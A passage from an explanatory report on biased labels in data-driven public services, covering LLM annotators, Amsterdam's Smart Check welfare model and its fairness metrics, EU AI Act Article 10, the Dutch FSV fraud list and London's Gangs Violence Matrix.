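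A person's own past labels also predict her next one better than her demographic group does, according to research that Occhipinti and colleagues cite. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026), Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim cite earlier work in which individuals often differed more than groups did. Das, Guha and Semaan trained 38 models on 19 Bengali datasets for *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) and found no significant link between the models' biases and the backgrounds of the datasets' developers. Their result is weak evidence about labellers, because the developers were mostly Muslim men from Bangladesh and had not necessarily applied the labels.

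The gap of 30 to 90 per cent in the invented example is therefore much larger than a typical gap. But averages over thousands of comments can hide a few that one group has the knowledge to judge and others lack, and a service that handles harassment will see many comments of this kind. Group membership is most useful for checking who is missing from the pool. It is a poor guide to how any one person will answer, so a recruiter who wants relevant experience should ask about it directly.

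Some disagreement is error. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 online annotators that included, as checks, questions on which most people in an earlier group had agreed. The annotators failed 11.6 per cent of these checks. An organisation that treated every unusual answer as a valuable perspective would keep many careless answers.

Statistical methods for finding careless workers can make the opposite mistake. A well-known one, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, assumes that each item has one true label and estimates how often each labeller gets it wrong. Applied to the remarks about kitchens, it would probably rate members of the targeted group as unreliable and give their answers less weight.

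The housing office has other ways to tell careless answers from real differences in judgement. It can test attention with questions that have a factual answer, such as whether a remark mentions a child. It can ask labellers for a short reason when they disagree, since a person who hasn't read the remark will struggle to give one. It can also look for patterns, because careless answers are scattered over all the remarks, while real differences in judgement tend to recur among the same people on the same kind of remark.

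### Whose judgements language models match

Many organisations now use large language models as labellers because they are fast and cheap. According to *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026), some earlier studies found that models matched or beat crowd workers, while others found that small changes in the wording of a prompt changed the labels.

Occhipinti and colleagues asked whose judgements the models reproduce. They had 23 models with downloadable weights rate tweets for intimacy, comments for offensiveness and e-mails for politeness, then compared these ratings with those of different groups of annotators. When the prompt didn't mention a group, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated people. The gap was small. On a scale where 1 means identical ratings, models trained to follow instructions had an average agreement score 0.047 higher with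 White annotators than with Black annotators.

Telling a model which group of annotators to imitate often made its ratings match that group's less closely. Models told to answer as a Black annotator moved further from Black annotators' real ratings of offensiveness, raising their ratings by 0.080 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the real difference was 0.052. Models told to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039, although women's ratings were almost exactly average. The ratings seemed to reflect a stereotype of who takes offence. Larger models matched annotators better overall but were no better at reproducing a particular group's ratings.

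Adding more detail to the profile doesn't reliably help either. Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested five models with every combination of up to nine characteristics. When giving characteristics helped at all, agreement with people was usually highest with one to three and lower with the full profile. Part of this pattern may be luck, because the comparison was between the best of many short profiles and a single full one.

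Models do much better at estimating what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 120 online comments for which the researchers already had answers from at least 50 members of each group. A single estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels. It was also more accurate than one person's guess about what their own group would say.

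A model with a consistent error can estimate a group's view more accurately than a few labels from its members. If 90 per cent of a group finds a remark abusive, each member's label is only a yes or a no, so the average of a handful of labels is rough. The expected squared error of an average of n labels is 0.9 × 0.1 / n, which is 0.018 for five people. A model that always guessed 80 per cent would have a squared error of only 0.01. The office would need ten labellers from the group to do better.

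The two studies are compatible if the office asks a model to estimate a group's answers rather than to play a member of the group. But Amin and colleagues' main test compared men, women and non-binary people, and a model's training data includes a great deal about them. They expect people to remain essential when a group is small or very specific, and when a decision is legitimate only if the people concerned take part. Both conditions apply to the south estate.

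### How a model's suggestions sway people

A common compromise is to let a model suggest labels and have people check them. Schroeder and colleagues tested this with quotations from conversations about vaccines in New York. Five people labelled each of 200 quotations by theme, either on their own or with suggestions from GPT-4, a 2023 model.

Without suggestions, a majority of annotators chose only 40 per cent of the labels that the model had picked. When annotators could see the model's suggestions, this rose to between 81 and 87 per cent, depending on how the screen displayed them. The theme "basing decisions on data" grew from 4 quotations to 19, which could have misled a health department about what persuades people to get vaccinated. The annotators felt more confident but did not work any faster, perhaps partly because they also had to rate the suggestions.

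The suggestions also made the model look better than it was. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 from 0 to 1, with lower scores for missing labels or adding wrong ones. It scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Newer models make better suggestions, but people may then trust them more and miss the errors that remain.

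People also miss mistakes in tasks that have a correct answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to correct each figure they rejected accepted more wrong ones, and a bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did, and people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

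Replacing the human checker with a second model doesn't guarantee independence. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), accuracy fell from 76 to 68 per cent when a model's input included an incorrect earlier label.

The housing office can still use a model, as long as labellers don't see its answer before giving their own. The designer has five labellers, at least three of them with experience of such remarks, judge each remark independently. The model separately estimates how many people in the targeted group would call it abusive. If its estimate is far from the labellers' answers, a member of staff rereads the remark and phones the tenant if in doubt. The office keeps all five answers and the model's estimate so that it can later check whether the labellers or the model better matched what the tenants said on the phone.

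## Testing labels for bias before a service relies on them

The invented housing office can check its labels against what tenants later say on the phone because it keeps all five labellers' answers. A service that investigates people should check its labels before it acts on them, because a mistake can send an official to an innocent person's home. Amsterdam tested its welfare model, Smart Check, more thoroughly than most cities would have, and still got an unexpected result. Most of its tests measured how well the model matched the labels, so they could show little about whether the labels were right.

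### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam screen welfare applications and pass doubtful ones to investigators, who can ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city adviser's figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more errors and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It also expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

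The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 inputs such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. They left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcode. They also chose a type of model whose scores staff could trace back to individual inputs, unlike Rotterdam's model. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

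Amsterdam's welfare fraud model predicted the label "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that staff could interpret this label in different ways, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. More than 50 per cent of the training examples had the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. All the examples came from past investigations, so the model had little evidence about the much larger number of people nobody had thought worth investigating.

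The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, opposed it. After three meetings the city had cut the number of inputs and dropped age, but in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It called the algorithm disproportionate, since only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. A page on the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, later credited the council with "valuable input" on the design. The council did influence the inputs, but the city continued the project against its main advice.

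### Four ways to count the first model's mistakes

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30 per cent more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14 per cent more likely than women.

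"Wrongly flagged" can mean several things. Lighthouse Reports published the following percentages for the first model, each of which answers a different question.

| Measure | Question | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | What share of all applicants did the model flag? | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | What share of all applicants did it flag wrongly? | 17.68% | 13.70% |
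| False positive rate | Of those not labelled investigation-worthy, what share did it flag? | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | Of those it flagged, what share were not labelled investigation-worthy? | 33.33% | 39.60% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the last because flags on their applications were more often mistaken. A defender of the model could quote the last row and a critic the third, and both figures would be correct.

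The groups also had different shares of positive labels, which the published figures reveal indirectly. If p is the share of a group labelled investigation-worthy, then 1 − p is the share that was not, and the false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by 1 − p:

Non-Dutch: 1 − p = 17.68 / 43.88 ≈ 0.40, so p ≈ 60%

Dutch: 1 − p = 13.70 / 25.86 ≈ 0.53, so p ≈ 47%

The city chose to equalise the false positive share, which is the proportion of all applicants in a group who are wrongly flagged. It argued that this would spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly, while the false discovery rate was mainly about efficiency. But equalising this share can still leave innocent applicants in one group at higher risk. If the model had wrongly flagged 10 per cent of each group, about 25 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate would have been flagged,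 compared with 19 per cent of the Dutch, because fewer non-Dutch applicants had a negative label. Someone who wants innocent people to face the same risk in both groups should compare false positive rates.

### What happens if some of the labels are wrong

All these percentages are calculated as if every label were correct. Suppose instead that the labels for Dutch applicants are all correct, but one in ten positive labels for non-Dutch applicants is wrong, perhaps because investigators were quicker to see a problem in a foreign applicant's paperwork. Suppose also that these errors are equally common whether or not the model flagged the person.

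The model flagged about 53 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, and about 35.4 of those 53 had a positive label. If one in ten of those positive labels were wrong, another 3.5 people would count as wrongly flagged. That would raise the total from 17.7 to 21.2, for a false discovery rate of 21.2 / 53.0 = 40 per cent.

| | Non-Dutch, labels as recorded | Non-Dutch, one positive label in ten wrong | Dutch, labels as recorded |
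|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation-worthy | 59.7% | 53.7% | 47.0% |
| False positive share | 17.7% | 21.2% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 45.9% | 25.9% |
| False discovery rate | 33.3% | 40.0% | 39.6% |

Non-Dutch applicants now have no advantage on the one measure where they had seemed better off. On the measure the city had chosen, they are 55 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged, instead of 29 per cent. The model's flags and the recorded labels are the same in both cases, so every fairness score computed from them is also the same, and the city could not use any calculation on those two columns to find out which case it was in.

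The estimate also depends on where the errors are assumed to fall. A model trained on biased labels may learn to flag the people investigators tend to mislabel. The false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would be about 45 per cent if the model had flagged everyone who was wrongly labelled, and would stay at 33 per cent if it had flagged none of them. If one in ten positive labels were wrong for Dutch applicants as well, their rate would rise to about 46 per cent and the original gap would largely return. To interpret the scores, the city would have needed to know how often labels were wrong in each group.

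The same doubt applies to the caseworkers. The city also tested their screening, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The published figures could mean that caseworkers were harder on Dutch applicants. They would also fit if investigators too readily confirmed suspicions about foreign applicants, because some of the caseworkers' wrong flags would then have been recorded as correct, making their treatment of foreigners look fairer than it was.

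Amsterdam's analysts stated the assumption explicitly for another model, which helped select addresses to investigate for illegal holiday rentals. They wrote on openresearch.amsterdam that they would compare false positive rates because "in this case we generally trust the labels". That may have been reasonable for holiday rentals, but it is a claim about the investigators' work and needs its own evidence.

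### Which kinds of equality a model can combine

A similar argument over fairness measures had already taken place in the United States, where ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk far more often than white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that these claims could both be true of the same scores, and that making high-risk ratings equally reliable for both groups made some difference in their error rates unavoidable.

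The argument rests on an identity, an equation that holds for any set of predictions:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, and p is the share of the group with the outcome. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, so it equals 1 minus the false discovery rate. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the outcome whom the model missed. For Amsterdam's first model, the published figures imply an FNR of about 41 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 56 per cent for Dutch ones. Putting the non-Dutch figures into the equation gives 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59 ≈ 0.44, which matches the published FPR.

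Suppose that p differs between two groups and PPV is the same. The first term on the right then differs and the second does not, so if FNR is also the same, FPR has to differ. This means that when groups have different rates of the outcome, a model with equal predictive value cannot also have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, unless it flags nobody wrongly or nobody correctly. In Chouldechova's data from Broward County, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants had reoffended by the tool's definition, so at least one of the two error rates had to differ at any cut-off where the predictive values were equal.

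The result does not prevent a model from equalising two of the three. Imagine two groups of 100 applicants, with 60 investigation-worthy people in one and 50 in the other:

| | Group with 60 | Group with 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 24 | 30 |
| Wrongly flagged | 12 | 15 |
| False discovery rate | 33% | 33% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 30% |
| False negative rate | 60% | 40% |

Innocent people are equally likely to be flagged in both groups, and flagged people are equally likely to warrant investigation. But the model misses more of the people in the first group who warrant investigation. A city might accept that in a fraud check. In the housing office, where a missed person gets no caseworker, equal miss rates would be the worst of the three properties to give up.

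The mathematical identity rules out only certain combinations of exact equality and does not prevent several gaps from shrinking together. Press accounts of Smart Check describe a stricter limit. Lighthouse Reports compares fairness testing to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another. The Pulitzer Center article concludes that a system built to one standard of fairness will inevitably violate others.

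Amsterdam's figures can illustrate how better information could narrow several gaps at once. Suppose better information had let the model keep every correct flag while cutting wrongful flags from 17.7 to 12 per 100 non-Dutch applicants, and from 13.7 to 9 per 100 Dutch ones. The gap between the two groups' false positive rates would fall from 18 percentage points to 13, the gap between their false discovery rates from 6.3 to 4.8, and the gap between their flag rates from 18.5 to 17.5. Trade-offs are more likely when a team only moves errors from one group to another, which is closer to what Amsterdam did next.

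The value of p in the identity also comes from the labels, so the difference in p between the groups may itself come from biased labels. If about one in five positive labels for non-Dutch applicants were wrong, the true share of people worth investigating would be 47 per cent in both groups, and the mathematical conflict would disappear. A team should therefore check its labels before it tells anyone that unequal error rates are mathematically unavoidable.

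### Reweighting, and the pilot that reversed the bias

The team knew that the city would cancel Smart Check unless they could correct the bias, so they reweighted the training data, making some rows count for more and others for less. Among the people labelled investigation-worthy, the team gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among everyone else, they did the opposite.

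A common formula weights the labels so that two groups have the same share of positives. Suppose each group has 100 people, with 60 positive labels in the first and 40 in the second. Each positive label in the first group gets a weight of 50/60, or 0.83, and each negative label gets 50/40, or 1.25. The weights are reversed for the second group. Both groups then count as 50 positives and 50 negatives, so inputs that merely reveal which group someone belongs to are less useful to the program for predicting the label.

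Reweighting changes how much the labels count, but it doesn't correct any of them. In the first group, the 60 positive rows all lose the same weight, including those that investigators labelled correctly. The method roughly offsets a difference between the groups if it came from biased labels, but keeps the model from learning the difference if it was real. The team could not tell which the method was doing without checking the labels.

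The revised model seemed to work on the earlier applications. Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially, and full-time parents, whom the first model had already wrongly flagged more often than other people, were at an even greater disadvantage. The city later confirmed that it had not tested for bias related to parenthood. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials in a letter that a model balanced by nationality could still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in particular postcodes.

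In 2023 the city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 new applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The journalists date the pilot from June to August, while Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a national list of government algorithms, gives April to July. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

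The model flagged too many people because it was trained on data in which over half the people were labelled investigation-worthy, a far higher share than in the population it screened. If 70 of every 1,000 applicants were investigation-worthy, then at the first model's error rates for Dutch applicants, it would correctly flag about 31 of them and wrongly flag about 240 of the other 930. Nearly nine flags in ten would be mistaken, compared with four in ten in the published figures. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold of 0.56, although the model would then have missed more of the 70.

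Nobody has explained the reversal. The mix of applicants may have changed, or investigators may have judged cases differently once their decisions had consequences. Part of it may be chance. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the men. If the rate for women was 22 per cent higher, it would be 18.3 per cent, a difference of 3.3 points. With 800 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 3.6 points, so a model that treated the sexes equally could have produced the gap. If the model wrongly flagged a larger share of both groups, the same relative gap would be harder to attribute to chance.

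It is also unclear how well the city could compare the model with its staff during the pilot. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which made a direct comparison impossible. But in the Pulitzer Center account, a person also reviewed each application.

### The decision to stop

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. He later said he would have found a heavily biased algorithm very difficult to justify. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, agreed that the city could not definitely rule out discrimination, but he and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. The city estimated that the pilot had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

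Stopping Smart Check was reasonable, since the model had met neither of its goals, and its errors now affected real applicants. But the city went back to caseworkers whose screening, by the city's own analysis, was biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, said the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory too.

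Better tests would probably not have persuaded the council. Its members objected to using an algorithm on everyone when few applications were fraudulent, an objection that applies at any error rate. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

The city's entry in the Algorithm Register, last edited in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. It still includes the conclusion, from tests before the pilot, that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

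### A test the housing office could run

In the invented housing office, officers now record after each visit whether weekly visits from a caseworker would help the tenant. The managers want to assign caseworkers from these answers and later train the model on them. The designer asks them first to agree on results that would make them stop. In Amsterdam, the project manager and the alderman looked at the same results and drew different conclusions, and a team that has spent years on a project will usually find a reason to continue. She drafts a rule with the managers and six tenants, three from each estate:

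> We will not use the officers' answers to assign caseworkers or train software if the rate at which they miss tenants in high need differs between the two estates by more than 10 percentage points; if they find no more tenants in high need than drawing lots would; or if we have interviewed fewer than 150 tenants on either estate. The head of housing will publish the results and the decision by 1 June. Nobody may change these limits after seeing the results.

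The rule is about missed tenants because the label brings help. If the office were looking for fraud, the first line would be about people wrongly flagged. Chouldechova makes a similar distinction between courts that use a risk score to set penalties and courts that use it to decide who gets support.

The 400 interviews that the designer planned earlier can serve as a relabelling audit, in which a second person judges the same cases without knowing the first answer. The interviewers see neither the officer's answer nor any model output, since either could sway them. In Amsterdam's first trial, experts rechecked applications that the model had flagged, which may have influenced them if they knew. One tenant in five has separate interviews with two interviewers. If the two often disagree, the office can't blame the officers for every difference between the interviews and the record.

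The sample has to include people who didn't get the label, since an audit of "yes" answers alone would never find a tenant wrongly marked "no". Where the label is rare, the office can sample the "yes" and "no" answers separately and weight the results. If officers had answered "yes" for 160 tenants and "no" for 840, and the interviewers saw 100 of each, every "yes" in the sample would stand for 1.6 tenants and every "no" for 8.4.

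Suppose the interviewers find 40 tenants in high need on each estate, and the officers had answered "yes" for 32 of them in the north and 20 in the south. The officers therefore missed 20 per cent in the north and 50 per cent in the south. With such small numbers, the true difference could be anywhere from about 10 to 50 percentage points. Even the low end reaches the limit, so the office should not use the answers yet. Smaller groups are harder to compare. The sample may include only five or six women on the south estate who speak little English, for example, so the designer reads their cases one by one instead of calculating a percentage.

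Interviewers can overlook the same tenants as the officers, such as one who hides a drinking problem or is ashamed of debt. The office therefore also needs an outcome that neither group decides, such as whether the tenant receives an eviction notice or loses their electricity in the next six months. That outcome must not depend on the original label. Amsterdam could not have checked its label by counting how many welfare payments officials later corrected, because officials mostly correct the payments they investigate.

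To collect this outcome properly, the office has to run the label for six months without acting on it. If caseworkers visited everyone labelled "yes", they might prevent the evictions that would have shown that the label was right. During this period, the office assigns caseworkers as before and keeps the new answers in a separate file. Interviewers still get immediate help for anyone in urgent need, even though this slightly distorts the comparison, and the office records that they did. If the label passes, the office could first use it for a randomly chosen half of new cases and keep the old method for the rest, to compare the two under real conditions before moving to routine monitoring.

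The data team should also choose its test data in advance. openresearch.amsterdam's *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning* reports that when Amsterdam's analysts tested the holiday-rental model, they changed how they divided the cases between training and testing, and the average disparity in false positive rates fell from 0.40 to 0.16. They had a good reason to change it, since they suspected that the first test set lacked a proper mix of cases. But if a team can keep trying new divisions until the figures look acceptable, the final figures are weak evidence that the model is fair. *The Fairness Handbook* (Muhammad, 2022), published by Amsterdam, offers a step-by-step plan for evaluating a model for bias that the team could adopt before it starts.

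Outsiders can repeat the tests without seeing anyone's file. Data protection law prevented Amsterdam from giving journalists its records on individual applicants, so the journalists sent the city their code, and officials ran it and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind that the organisation knows of. The journalists got results for eight demographic splits, before and after reweighting, and found the bias against parents that the city had missed. They had to trust the city's calculations, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. A tenants' group could ask the housing office for the same arrangement.

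### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this work compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing whether people are eligible for public benefits and services. A model like Smart Check would very probably count as high-risk, and so might the housing office's software if the invented city were in the EU.

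Article 10 deals with the data that developers use to train and test such systems. The version on the Commission's website, European Commission's *Article 10*, includes amendments made in July 2026. It requires suitable practices for managing data, and four of them bear directly on labels:

- how developers prepare the data, which explicitly includes annotation and labelling;
- what they assume the data measure and represent;
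- whether the data contain biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination; and
- what they do to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

The data must also fit the system's purpose, adequately represent the people the system will affect, and have as few errors and gaps as possible.

The duty to state assumptions may prove the most useful of these for labels. A developer who has to write down what "investigation-worthy" measures would have to admit that it records an investigator's opinion, and a regulator could then ask how anyone had checked that opinion. But Article 10 does not specify a fairness measure, set a maximum gap between groups or mention relabelling. Ceccon and colleagues complain that such European rules leave practitioners to guess how much effort is sufficient. A developer could arguably satisfy a lenient regulator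 by comparing error rates on the recorded labels, even though that test cannot detect a biased label.

Technical standards are meant to fill in the details, and a system that follows the official ones is presumed to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest are still in development.

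Partly because of this delay, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules. As of December 2026, Article 10 does not apply to anyone. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already in use before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A city that launched something like Smart Check in spring 2027 could therefore run it for about three years before Article 10 applied, provided it made no significant design changes.

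Comparing error rates by ethnicity or health requires data that European law treats as especially sensitive. The part of the law that permits testers to use such data is already in force. The July amendments moved this permission from Article 10 to a new Article 4a, and extended it beyond developers of high-risk systems to the organisations that use them and to other AI systems. The tester must show that other data, including anonymised or synthetic data, would not be enough. The tester must also restrict access, keep the data secure and delete them once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends. Nobody else may receive or access the data. This last condition seems hard to reconcile with having an independent body hold the data, but Amsterdam's method of running outsiders' code and returning totals might satisfy it.

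The housing office can compare its two estates without any of these data. If it also wants to know whether officers overlook disabled tenants, it must check that it meets each condition in Article 4a and explain in writing why it cannot find this out without such data.

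## Documenting, correcting and retiring labels in use

Tests before launch check how one team uses a label for one purpose. Later, other teams copy it into their own files, often without the notes that explain it, and it can stay there long after anyone needs it. Two government lists, one Dutch and one British, did much of their harm this way.

### The Dutch tax authority's fraud list

From November 2013 to February 2020, the Dutch tax authority kept a database of suspicions called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), roughly "fraud alert facility". The fullest account is *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021), an investigation by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which obtained a copy of the database. The database held 542,284 records on at least 244,273 people, some of them children, and the records meant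 very different things.

| Type of record | Number | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| Tax returns and benefit claims | 386,475 | Cases that selection rules had picked out for a check, but also about 1,500 victims of fraud |
| Tips | 46,734 | Reports from neighbours, companies, the police and other public bodies |
| Projects and other | 63,340 | Many police reports |
| Requests for information | 45,735 | Cases where another public body had asked about someone |

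Staff ticked a box marked "fraud" on about 181,000 of the records in the first row, or 46.9 per cent. One department uploaded tax returns in bulk with the box ticked by default. An official there told the regulator that about 80 per cent of the returns had needed a correction, so about one in five had not. The official also conceded that an incorrect return isn't necessarily fraud, and said that staff had assumed nobody would act on the tick.

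Other staff did use the database. More than 5,000 employees had access to it in 2019, when the authority found that only about 1,300 needed it. The authority then changed the web address from "fsv" to "fsv2" and gave the new one to those 1,300, but did not revoke anyone else's permission. Counter staff could see whether a person was listed but not why. Debt collectors consulted the database, and three models for checking VAT returns counted a listing as a sign of risk. Two of the three departments that entered suspicions did not normally record the results of investigations, so disproved suspicions stayed on file.

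In April 2022 the regulator fined the finance minister €3.7 million. Its decision, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022), describes how some people listed in FSV faced extra checks, and how the tax authority automatically refused some requests to repay a debt in instalments because the person was listed. Internal instructions had also treated Turkish, Moroccan or Eastern European nationality as a reason for further checks. Yet the regulator found a nationality in only about 2,000 of the records. A search of the database would have shown few signs of ethnic bias, because officials had used nationality earlier, when they decided whom to check.

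There was almost no way to remove someone from the list. The software had no real delete function, though a few senior staff could hide records and did so about 4,000 times, mostly for duplicates and incomplete entries. The authority told the regulator during the investigation that it should have destroyed records after seven years, but it erased none until 27 February 2020. That day it deleted the 52 per cent of records that dated from before 2014 and switched the database off. An internal review had concluded in January 2019 that FSV broke privacy law, and journalists had started asking questions a few weeks before the shutdown.

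Most people never knew they were listed, even if they asked to see their data. The regulator's chair said in Associated Press' *Dutch watchdog slams tax office fraud list as privacy breach* that they therefore "could not defend themselves". The tax authority began writing to them only after parliament demanded it in 2021. By early 2022 about 200,000 people had received a letter, but only about half of them had learned why they were in the database.

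### FSV and the childcare benefits scandal

In the childcare benefits scandal, the same tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, often over small mistakes in their paperwork, and demanded that they repay the whole benefit, which for some came to tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

FSV and the childcare benefits scandal overlapped only in part, although Van Schie and colleagues treat them as one case. About 7,000 people who had sought redress over childcare benefits were also in FSV, according to government answers to members of parliament on privacy-web.nl. Only 10 per cent of FSV records concerned benefits of any kind. DutchNews.nl (2022) reported that the regulator had already fined the tax authority €2.75 million over the scandal, particularly for treating dual nationality as a risk. The harsh repayment rules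 in the scandal did not depend on FSV.

FSV could make it harder for a parent to recover from an accusation. Benefits officials sometimes ticked "fraud" before they had finished investigating because the case looked obvious. Staff could then consult FSV when a parent asked to repay in instalments. The government later admitted that some people had suffered disproportionate harm because officials had given them the fraud label too easily. In 2013 the authority had also used initial data from FSV for the model that rated the risk of benefit claims, so any mistakes in the list may have influenced decisions about people who were never on it.

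The government has tried to count the people FSV harmed. Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2023), a letter from the state secretary for finance, divides the people it covers into three groups. FSV had affected 17,337 people, about 6.5 per cent of the total. Another 113,298 had suffered a setback, such as a corrected tax return, that the authority attributed to other causes. The authority found no effect on the remaining 136,598. The first group included 3,263 people whose benefits officials had reduced or stopped with no explanation on file.

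These figures come from research by the authority itself and the consulting firm PwC. The authority had not kept track of who looked at which record, so for many people "no effect" can only mean that nobody found a trace of one. The researchers did find 300 e-mails or other messages that had passed FSV information about 510 people to outside organisations. All the recipients said they had not acted on it and would delete it. But the search covered shared mailboxes, and nobody can now reconstruct what officials said on the phone. By March 2025 almost 13,000 people had received compensation of between €375 and just over €1,000, according to DutchNews.nl's *Cash compensation for 13,000 people on tax office blacklist* (2025). Most of the others received only an apology.

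### London's Gangs Violence Matrix

London's Metropolitan Police created the Gangs Violence Matrix after the 2011 riots. BBC News' *Met Police remove 374 names from gangs matrix* reports that the list was meant to identify both people at risk of committing gang violence and people at risk of becoming its victims. SCL's *Met Police’s use of gang member intelligence gathering database breaches DPA 1998* (2018) reports that each of London's 32 boroughs ran its own version, and the central database combined them.

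According to Amnesty International's 2018 report *Trapped in the Matrix*, the Matrix listed 3,806 people in October 2017, 78 per cent of whom were Black. By the police's figures, Black people made up 27 per cent of those responsible for serious youth violence. Officers rated each person red, amber or green according to a "harm score", and 40 per cent of those listed had a score of zero.

The police shared the list with councils and, either directly or through the councils, with housing associations, job centres and schools. Few of these organisations could judge how strong the evidence was. Amnesty described a family who, more than a year after their son died, received a letter threatening them with eviction unless he stopped his involvement with gangs.

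In November 2018 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data regulator, ordered the police to reform the Matrix within six months. The ICO accepted that the database had a valid purpose but found that boroughs used it inconsistently. The police had not clearly distinguished victims from offenders and had shared the data too widely. Some boroughs kept informal lists of people the police had already removed from the Matrix, and continued to monitor them.

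One leak shows how quickly a label can spread. In January 2017 the police sent Newham Council a version of the list with 203 names that should have been blacked out. A council employee forwarded it to 44 people inside and outside the council, and rival gang members later got photographs of it through Snapchat. Some people on the list then became victims of violence. The ICO could not establish whether the leak had contributed to the violence, but it fined the council £145,000 in 2019.

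The police removed 374 people after the ICO's order, and insisted that the Matrix "saved lives". A review for the mayor found that people tended to offend less after the police listed them, but the listing may not have been the cause. Officers usually add people when their offending is at its worst, and many would probably have offended less afterwards anyway. In 2022 the police settled a case brought by the human rights organisation Liberty. They accepted that the Matrix had operated unlawfully, and agreed to remove more than 1,000 people they considered low risk and to normally tell people who asked whether they were on it. They replaced the Matrix with the Violence Harm Assessment in February 2024.

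### How a label can create its own evidence

When an official added someone to FSV, the software showed how many times that person was already in it. The reason, according to the authority's privacy review, was that one report meant nothing but two could justify an investigation. But if the same rule picked out someone's tax return two years in a row, that person would also have two records, and the official would see what looked like separate suspicions.

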